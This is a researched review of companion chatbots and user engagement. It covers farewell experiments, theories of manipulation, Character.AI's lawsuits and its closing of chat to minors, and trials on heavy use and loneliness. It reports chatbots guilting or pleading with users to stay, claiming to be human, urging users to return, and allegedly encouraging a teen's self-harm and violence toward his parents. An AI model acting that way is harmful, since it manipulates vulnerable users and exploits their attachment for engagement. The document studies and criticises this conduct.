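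A third participant described repeatedly reassuring her companion that she loved him. Guilt had no detectable effect in the experiment, but several of these users seem to have felt obligated to their companions, perhaps because that feeling takes time to develop. The researchers recruited people who had formed romantic attachments, including some who had posted about them online, so the interviews cannot measure how common such experiences are.

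Other evidence is consistent with this but inconclusive. Rauh and colleagues told five apps that they were about to unsubscribe and delete them. Nomi pleaded with them to stay, Replika and Linky asked why they would do this, and HiWaifu replied with a mildly reproachful scene in which the character walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. One message per app is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test found similar behaviour in apps that the original audit had not covered. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who already want a long conversation may be more likely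 to turn to romance.

None of the farewell experiments included minors, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a priority for future work. The closest to a test is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the US advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, working with another, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots. They logged 173 instances of "emotional manipulation and addiction", or three to four an hour. These included chatbots demanding more of the child's time or saying they had felt abandoned, but also chatbots claiming to be human. When the researchers took breaks, many chatbots sent messages urging them to return.

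The project shows that accounts registered to teenagers received such messages in 2025. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these accounts received more of them than adults' accounts did. Adults were using the accounts, so it also cannot show whether real teenagers would have stayed longer, though the adults reported feeling some compulsion to continue longer than they had meant to.

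### Manipulation, persuasion and warmth

Few people would call it manipulation when a host says "Leaving already?" to a guest. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and the same reply to a goodbye can be manipulative on one account but not on another. An example is Jessie's most plaintive reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or feelings that fall short of the manipulators' own standards, for example by making someone feel guilty over nothing. By this account, a distressed friend who begs for company is not manipulating anyone, because concern is a fitting response to distress. Jessie pleads for the same concern, but there is no good evidence of a need behind the plea. But Noggle's account also requires someone trying to lead the user astray. An operator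 that wrote the plea, or kept it knowing its effect, would qualify. If the plea emerged from training and nobody noticed, it is hard to say who manipulated the user.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that online manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Jessie's plea is hardly hidden, though the operator's interest in longer sessions may be. The cliffhanger fits this definition better. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, although his participants noticed it to some degree.

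Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect people either. The volunteers who comforted Jessie knew she was a machine. Michal Luria, who studies how people relate to computers, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI but respond socially anyway.

In Michael Klenk's 2022 account, the fault in manipulation is carelessness. A manipulator wants a certain result and, unlike a persuader, does not care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it. If a user has been rehearsing for a job interview, "There are two practice questions left, do you want to finish?" may also keep them talking, but it gives them a reason they can weigh and reject. If a system produces Jessie's plea because earlier users answered it, it does so whether or not this user has any reason to stay.

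This account fits engagement training better than the other two, because an operator can be careless without meaning to deceive anyone. Awkwardly, it also implies that "Sleep well, I enjoyed this", a kind message that lets the user go, would be manipulation if an operator chose it only because it brings people back.

Rauh and colleagues count an interface as a "dark pattern" if it steers users for the designer's benefit at the expense of the users' welfare, whatever the designer intended. The difficulty is showing that users are worse off. An 82-second delay is trivial for most adults at lunchtime, but the same delay repeated at midnight on a school night is easier to count as harm.

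Warmth is hard to tell from manipulation by wording alone. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a ChatGPT companion that, as a parent might, wished him well as he left for school and said it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, would normally count an invitation to return as an engagement hook, along with cliffhangers and making users feel guilty for being away. It makes an exception for users who have explicitly asked for a companion. This protects ordinary friendliness, but on a companion app it could also excuse Jessie's plea.

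For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a chatbot with undisclosed conversational goals. Its persistent questions made some of them feel "pushed". The researchers suggest judging a conversation by whether it leaves the user with more clarity, choice and confidence. The ChatGPT companion's send-off meets that standard, since the user was already free to leave. Jessie's plea does not, because it makes leaving harder for her user and misleads him about how his leaving would affect her.

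### Whether age changes the verdict

On Noggle's account, the user's age makes little difference to whether a chatbot's plea to stay is manipulative, because the guilt it provokes is unfounded at any age, though a user's youth may make the wrong more serious. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, age can affect whether the plea is manipulative, since a 12-year-old may miss a tactic that an adult sees through. That is plausible, but no one has yet compared children with adults when they say goodbye to a chatbot.

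Klenk's account raises a different problem, because adults often steer children without giving them reasons. A father might turn tooth-brushing into a race instead of explaining decay to his daughter. He is excused because he does it for her sake, but an operator that delays a child's bedtime to lengthen a session can't claim that excuse.

Age also affects consent. An adult can knowingly choose a jealous, clinging character and enjoy the drama, including the pleas not to leave. A 13-year-old may enjoy it just as much, but her choice is weaker evidence that she understands how the character is affecting her, and she has had less practice at leaving someone who begs her to stay. The operator can keep the story and still have the character let her go when she says she has to sleep.

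## Character.AI: from a one-hour notice to closing open-ended chat to minors

Until November 2025, Character.AI let teenagers hold open-ended chats (conversations with no set plot or end) with its characters. It then began closing these chats to everyone under 18. Over the previous year, it had tried milder measures, including a notice after an hour of use and a daily time limit. It made these changes while parents were suing it over harm to their children.

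### What the families alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied farewells). In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), she alleged that Character.AI had designed a defective product, failed to warn families about it and encouraged minors to spend hours a day with its characters.

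Sewell began using the app around his 14th birthday, in April 2023. According to allegations summarised in ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, within four or five months he had become withdrawn and was spending more time alone in his room. He became severely sleep-deprived and left his school basketball team. His parents limited his screen time, and he allegedly deceived them to get around the limits. They also found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia says in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that she discovered his relationship with a character only after his death.

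Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had built its chatbots to hook children. She listed human-like mannerisms, constant agreement, detailed memory, possessiveness and encouragement of long conversations. In her lawsuit, she adds that the company emailed Sewell about the app several times, and cites the company's earlier description of a "closed-loop strategy" of training a model, letting people chat with it and feeding their conversations back into training. This strategy resembles what Chai did, but the description doesn't establish that Character.AI trained its chatbots to prolong conversations.

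Two Texas families brought another suit, over children aged 11 and 17. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports their allegations that a chatbot encouraged the teenager to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to their restrictions on his screen time. If both families' accounts are right, parental limits failed in one home because the child evaded them, and in the other the app itself encouraged anger about them.

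The timing of Sewell's decline fits Garcia's belief that the app harmed him, but it also fits the possibility that he turned to the app more as his mood worsened. Both could be true. The company's logs could help show whether his use rose before or after he began losing sleep. Garcia testified that she had not seen her son's last messages, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

### A ruling about design, then settlements

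In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that these included wrongful death and that she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. On a motion to dismiss, a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

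She did decide that the app could count as a product under product liability law. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as limiting this to claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design. A character's plea to stay is harder to classify, because it is text but may also result from how the operator trained the chatbot.

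Google remained in the case partly as the alleged maker of a component. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations behind that theory, including that Google invented the underlying model and supplied cloud computing.

The defendants had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government restriction, covered the chatbots' output. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. That right did not prevent Character.AI from closing its own chats, but it could matter a great deal if a legislature ordered every operator to close theirs.

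In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, including the Texas families' suit, on terms they did not disclose. No jury weighed the evidence, so the claims about attachment and addictive design remain allegations.

### From an hourly notice to a closed chat

The company announced its first time measure in December 2024. *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* describes a notice that told users when they had spent an hour on the platform. Under-18s had less freedom than adults to modify the notice. The company also promised parental controls and more prominent reminders that characters were not real people.

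The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the average user spent 98 minutes a day in the app in 2024. If the notice appeared after an hour of total use in a day, the average user would have seen it on a typical day. If it appeared only after an hour of continuous use, someone who chatted for 98 minutes over four visits might never have seen it. Users who did see the notice could keep chatting.

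In March 2025 the company added an optional report to parents on their child's activity. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) notes that teenagers could deactivate it in their own settings. A teenager hiding heavy use from his parents, as Sewell allegedly did, could leave it off.

All these protections also depended on the user's stated age. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examines four services' practices from July to September 2025. eSafety found that Character.AI had a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters, fewer characters and the hourly notice. But none of the four services had robust age checks, so a 14-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth could miss the under-18 version.

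On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, and the company planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Mashable that this was "the right thing to do" given the open questions about long-term effects on teenagers. He also cited OpenAI's admission, after the death of teenage ChatGPT user Adam Raine, that long conversations can become unpredictable. The company faced regulatory pressure too, as the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and six other companies over chatbots' effects on children.

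| Date | Measure for under-18s | Effect on chat time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (announced) | Notice after one hour | None unless the user chose to stop |
| March 2025 | Optional activity report to parents | None directly |
| 29 October 2025 | Daily limit on open-ended chat | Two hours, due to fall |
| 25 November 2025 | Deadline for ending open-ended chat | None allowed |

The reduction may have been less gradual than planned. In the week the ban began, Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that under-18s had been limited to two hours a day since the October notice. Access for most had started to ramp down only the day before.

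Teenagers could still use parts of the app. Roth (2025), in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*, describes a replacement for the chats in which users make choices in structured adventures with the same characters. The company could therefore still compete for teenagers' time, although a structured story offers places to stop that an open-ended private conversation lacks.

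The change reached countries at different times. eSafety reports that Character.AI removed chat for Australian under-18s and introduced age checks there in early 2026. The regulator relied on the company's answers and did not test them.

### Checking who is an adult

The ban required better age assurance than a typed-in birthday. *Character ai under 18 chat ban* describes a model that estimates age from the kinds of characters a user chooses and from other site and third-party information. The company applied it to new and existing users. PiunikaWeb reports that anyone the model classified as under 18 went straight to the restricted version. An adult could appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification service, and then an identity document if the selfie was inconclusive.

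A model that flags likely minors will miss some of them and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its model flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. The app restricts 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also restricts 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged. With a stricter setting, the app would catch more minors but ask more adults for a photograph or an identity document.

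These rates are invented. Character.AI does not appear to have published its own, or to have reported how many minors lost access, got back in as supposed adults or moved to other apps. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ban reduced minors' use of companion chatbots.

### What teenagers wrote about overuse

Two studies of Reddit posts give the fullest account of why teenagers find these chats hard to leave. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) searched Character.AI forum posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit". A language model selected those that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17, and the researchers checked its choices by hand. That left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

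A researcher then labelled the posts. The labels for reasons to start and stop came from the posts themselves. Those for heavy use followed a standard six-part model of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with other things and draws them back after quitting.

The teenagers gave emotional reasons for starting more often than playful ones. Coping with stress or distress came up in 39 posts, loneliness in 24 and mental health support in 13, compared with 10 for creative writing or role-play and 8 for entertainment. One user had built a character as a substitute father. Others had started with stories or favourite film characters and found the endless possibilities hard to give up.

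Sixty posts expressed frustration with the writer's own use, 43 described attachment to a character and 40 described putting the app before everything else. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. There is less evidence that use typically grew over time. Thirteen posts described casual use that became serious and five described an increase in use, so at most 6% of the sample directly described growing use. In some of these accounts, low mood came first. One user went from occasional to daily use while sinking into depression.

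Relapse appeared in 15 posts. Some teenagers resolved to quit and deleted the app, then reinstalled it when they felt low, which suggests that deleting it did not address why they wanted it. Others missed particular characters or felt they had abandoned them.

In 40 posts, teenagers described realising that the app was harming them. In 18, they used it less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things. In another 17, they had left because stricter filters made the chats dull or frustrating. Filters can therefore reduce use without any time limit, but in six posts teenagers mentioned trying similar sites after unwelcome changes. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend natural stopping points, a way to save a conversation and gentle prompts about life offline. These ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them.

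The second, broader study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities about several chatbots. Keyword searches and screening for signs of a teenage writer narrowed the set, and a language model then extracted passages about attachment, distress and related problems. A program checked that each passage matched the original post word for word. Software grouped the resulting 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by similarity, and two researchers then interpreted the groups, settling on 53 topics.

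Many accounts in this study describe a sense of obligation. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another reported having a panic attack when they found the site down. Some copied old conversations to new accounts or rebuilt a character elsewhere, though one wrote that the copy would not feel like the same companion. These users believed they were losing someone in particular, as well as giving up a habit.

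The posts also include reactions to age restrictions. One teenager who had used an app to manage their mental health lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers and exposure. Some supported protection for younger users but wanted operators to block sexual material and set sensible limits instead of removing chat.

Like the Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues analysed, these accounts cannot show how common overuse is or what caused it. In both studies, the researchers looked for accounts of problems, so teenagers who used chatbots without difficulty were unlikely to be included. People who quit easily may never write about it, which would make quitting look harder than it usually is. The researchers inferred ages from the text and could not check the writers' use, diagnoses or circumstances.

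### Closing chat or limiting it

A full ban addresses harm that can occur within any time limit. A teenager with a two-hour allowance can still spend both hours with a character that tells her that her friends don't understand her. If the harm comes from attachment or from what the characters write, shorter use may reduce it only slightly. Closing open-ended chat to minors removes both, along with the operator's reason to make those chats harder for them to leave. A ban is also easier to check than a promise that a chatbot will behave well through thousands of private conversations.

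In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. But Meetali Jain, who also represents plaintiffs, told Nolan that the company had kept the features that foster dependence, which affect adults too. Those features also affect any minor the age check misses.

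Jain also raised the effect of a sudden cut-off on young people who had become dependent. Jones mentions anguish among young heavy users, and the Reddit accounts of grief over deleted characters make this unsurprising. But there is no count of the teenagers who were badly distressed, and no follow-up on whether they felt better or worse three months later. Distress at losing a chatbot is also weak evidence that keeping it would have been better for them.

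The two-hour limit was abrupt for the heaviest users. A teenager who spent 89 hours a week on the app would have been limited to 14 hours a week from the first day, a cut of 84%, while someone who chatted for half an hour a day would have noticed nothing until the ban. A limit that started from each user's recent average and fell by a fifth each week would be gentler on the first teenager, but it would also let them use the app heavily for longer, which is hard to defend if the chats are dangerous.

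Displacement is a stronger objection to a ban by one company. In eSafety's review, Character.AI directed users to help when it detected mentions of self-harm, while Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not. A distressed teenager who moved from Character.AI to one of those apps could have ended up with less protection. An industry-wide ban would reduce that risk, though a teenager could still turn to a general assistant or an overseas app.

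A similar bill is before Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the hearing where Garcia testified, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, a day before Character.AI's announcement. As introduced, it would forbid operators to let minors use AI companions and require them to verify users' ages by more than a self-declared birth date. Chatbots would also have to disclose, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, that they are not human. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

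It goes further than Garcia's own requests to the Senate. She asked for age assurance, safety testing, crisis procedures and a ban on romantic or sensual output to children, but not for closing companions to minors altogether. Her proposals would allow the creative and supportive uses that some of the Reddit writers valued, but would rely on operators to keep characters within those bounds. Some of the same writers described characters that turned sexual after users had said they were underage.

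California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to broad bans in October 2025 when he vetoed a state bill that he thought might unintentionally keep minors from AI tools. Government Technology reports that he argued this would leave young people unprepared for a world full of AI. That is a good argument against banning homework help, but a much weaker one against banning a simulated girlfriend for a 13-year-old, since learning to use AI does not require one. It is hard to write a definition that separates the two uses when the same chatbot can do both.

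The case for closing open-ended chat is strongest for minors who have never used a companion, because they have no attachment to lose and most can find stories and conversation elsewhere. Those already attached stand to lose more from a sudden end. Character.AI gave all its young users the same four weeks, but an operator could treat the two groups differently by refusing new under-18 accounts at once and giving existing users a few weeks' notice, a falling time limit, a copy of their chats and a way to reach human support.

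## Whether heavy use causes harm: the OpenAI and MIT trial and studies of adolescents

Time limits make most sense if spending longer with a chatbot is itself harmful. The best-known evidence that it might be comes from a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to talk.

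### How the trial worked

The researchers enrolled 2,539 US adults and analysed the results of 981, whose average age was 40. Participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, and received $100 for finishing the study. They had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit.

The trial had nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of chatting and three kinds of topic. A third of the participants typed, a third spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and a third spoke to a more expressive voice that the researchers had prompted to be emotionally engaging. Within each third, some participants got a personal question to discuss each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics.

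Each week the participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use covered compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with one extra standard deviation of daily usage time, among people who started with the same score.

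| Outcome (scale) | Average at first measurement | Difference after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 | +0.04 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The loneliness scale has eight questions, so a one-step change in one answer moves the score by 0.125. On these figures, someone whose daily use was three standard deviations above average would finish only 0.09 points lonelier than an average user, but would score 0.3 points higher on emotional dependence, which is more noticeable.

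The trial also involved very little use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. In the Aura logs, the child with the heaviest use spent almost three hours a day on AI apps. The trial can't show what happens at that level of use, and its participants used the chatbot too little for a three-hour reminder to matter.

### How loneliness could cause heavy use

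Suppose two participants both start with a loneliness score of 2.0. In the second week, one of them goes through a breakup. She begins chatting for 15 minutes a night instead of 5 and finishes the month at 2.6. The other carries on as before and finishes at 2.0. The heavier user ends up lonelier, but the breakup caused both the extra chatting and the extra loneliness. The chatbot may have helped her, if she would otherwise have finished at 2.8.

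This is reverse causation, or something close to it, because the user's troubles drive the use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which accounts for people who were already lonely when they joined but not for the breakup, since both women started with the same score.

A trial could settle whether heavy use causes harm by assigning how long participants chat. For example, it could cap one group at five minutes a day and ask another to chat for thirty. If the second group were lonelier at the end, the extra time would be the most likely cause.

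Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because the trial had no group that went without one, and holidays or the time of year could explain both.

### What the random assignment showed

Voice and topic are a better basis for claims about cause. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than those who typed, and those who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Both voice groups were also very slightly less lonely. People given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. These results don't fit the simple theory that a warmer voice or a more intimate subject makes people more dependent.

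Adjusting for time weakens even these comparisons, because whether people were assigned to text or voice affected how long they chatted. Typists averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the expressive-voice group but unusually keen for a typist. Comparing people who spent the same time could make typing look worse than it is if keen people are more prone to dependence.

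The three chatbots differed in what they said as well as in whether people typed or spoke to them. According to an automated classifier, the expressive voice chatbot ignored the user's discomfort or need for space in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for the text chatbot. The text chatbot also validated people's feelings more often.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same trial, examined whom participants said they would choose to talk to about personal issues, before and after the 28 days. The trial's design is better suited to this question than to the earlier one. Participants answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both.

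| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues compared the topic groups without adjusting for time spent. The shift towards AI was clearly larger with personal or freely chosen topics than with impersonal ones, but the shift away from humans was clearly larger only with personal topics. This is fairly good evidence that a month of intimate conversation with a chatbot makes adults more willing to confide in chatbots and less willing to confide in people.

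The evidence has weaknesses. The analysis left out three in five of the people who enrolled, many because they had skipped daily tasks or surveys, and the groups differed by up to 11 percentage points in their initial preference for AI. The researchers adjusted for that difference but could not rule out others. They also measured what people said they would do, and people who say they would talk to ChatGPT about a problem may still turn to someone they know.

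The paper also includes two experiments in which 944 adults talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those assigned to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to the stranger. People rated the chatbot's support above the stranger's only if they had asked for a chatbot.

### Changing how warmly a chatbot behaves

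Those trials varied the topic or the partner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that strengthens or weakens a trait when added to a model's internal activity as it writes. Strengthening the relationship-seeking trait made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while weakening it made the chatbot cold and formal.

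The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers separately randomised whether participants discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

On a 100-point scale, people assigned to the warmer settings reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people assigned to the colder ones. They also felt more understood, by 10 points, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6. They initially rated their chatbots 11 points more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off.

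In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" increasing while "liking" declines, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The warmer settings raised the share of people with this pattern by roughly four percentage points, or about one extra person for every 23 exposed. The pattern describes whether someone's feelings rose or fell over a month and isn't a diagnosis of dependence.

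Attachment was strongest at a moderately warm setting, and the most effusive chatbot put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment. A rule aimed only at effusive companions could miss the more restrained ones that people grow attached to.

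None of this had a measurable effect on mental health within the month. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold settings was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and connection to other people, the difference was 0.04 in favour of the warm settings, which could easily be chance. These results make a large average harm or benefit over four weeks unlikely.

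People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate study, in which people talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that the politics group had improved while the emotional group stayed the same. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, although they hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

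Participants easily noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*, a study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile built from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they shared information and responded to advice. Neither study can rule out a larger effect from a companion that remembers a year of someone's life.

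### When companions relieve loneliness

Julian De Freitas, whose experiments showed how a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can delay someone's departure, also worked on *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Adults rated their loneliness before and after talking to a companion, over a single session in one experiment and seven days in another, with a control group. Companions relieved loneliness and, according to the version published in 2026, did so about as well as talking to another person. The researchers also compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy, to test whether feeling heard explained the relief.

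These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding of no lasting effect, because someone can feel less alone after a conversation and be just as lonely a month later. In their study, people's mood after talking to the warmer chatbots was about 2.5 points better than after talking to the colder ones, but the advantage shrank over the month. The relief still matters, particularly to a person who has nobody else to talk to that evening.

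The result also depends on what companion use is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day. Compared with the games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming. If that result holds up, companion chat isn't unusually addictive for the average person, though a trial of ordinary volunteers is weak evidence about the few who become heavily attached.

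Benefits may be greatest for people who are already lonely. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. This is also a correlation, so the objections to blaming chatbots for heavy users' loneliness apply equally to crediting them with higher well-being.

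The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* also finds mixed evidence. It describes the evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness as emerging, and dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as causal effects across the population. The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy, but it doesn't carry over to chatbots that play a romantic partner.

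### Following users for a year

Experiments lasting a few weeks could miss harm that builds slowly. Two studies followed people for about a year, without assigning anyone to use a chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them an average of 12 months later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to use them more for company and to disclose more to them. But after the researchers accounted for initial well-being and current use, intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

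Heavy users at the start were more likely to be heavy users at follow-up, and heavy users at follow-up had lower well-being. This indirect link was tiny. One standard deviation more intensity at the start was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower through this path. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association with lower well-being.

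This could mean that chatbots displaced friends, or that people who had lost touch with their friends turned to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is unclear. They also lost nearly two-thirds of their original sample. If the users who fared worst were the least likely to reply, the study would understate the problem.

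In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year, which let them test both directions. They found that an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

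Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that loneliness seems to lead people to chatbots and that chatbots can then make it worse. Both claims are plausible, but the second depends on one question in an exploratory analysis. The evidence for the first is less surprising and probably more reliable.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be slightly less lonely at the next survey, but they also tended to become more anxious about social situations, which predicted more loneliness later. A chatbot could therefore comfort a student in the short term but later make socialising a little harder, so even the direction of an effect can be hard to determine. The study did not establish that either effect was causal.

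### What is known about minors

The trials by Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues enrolled only adults, and no comparable trial appears to have enrolled minors. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that findings about adults may not apply to teenagers. Age may not affect dependence in the way one would expect, since older participants in Fang and colleagues' exploratory analysis finished slightly more dependent than younger ones. It would be rash to extend that trend to 13-year-olds, who are still learning how friendships work.

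Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) report the closest experiment with younger users in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every child read two short conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot advised a student whose ideas classmates had ignored. In the relational version, the chatbot said things like "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the transparent version, it was still supportive but mentioned that AI has no feelings and used more impersonal, informational language.

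| Children's average rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The gap in closeness is about six-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of wording. The paper's abstract describes the two styles as similarly helpful, but the averages for helpfulness differ by more than those for trust. If children do find the relational style more helpful, an operator that removed it would take away something useful to them as well as a way of keeping them engaged.

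Children chose the relational chatbot more often than the transparent one, and parents were more likely than children to prefer the transparent one. The children who preferred the relational style had, on average, poorer relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety than the other children. This suggests that a warm chatbot appeals most to children who get the least warmth elsewhere, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't show that poor relationships caused the preference.

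Because the same children rated both conversations, the experiment gives good evidence that the style of a conversation affects how close a child feels to a chatbot. But the children read about another student for a few minutes and did not talk to a chatbot themselves. The experiment didn't test whether they would return to a chatbot the next day, see less of their friends or feel worse after a month. The relational version also combined several features, so it isn't clear whether the promises, the praise or the absence of a reminder about feelings mattered most.

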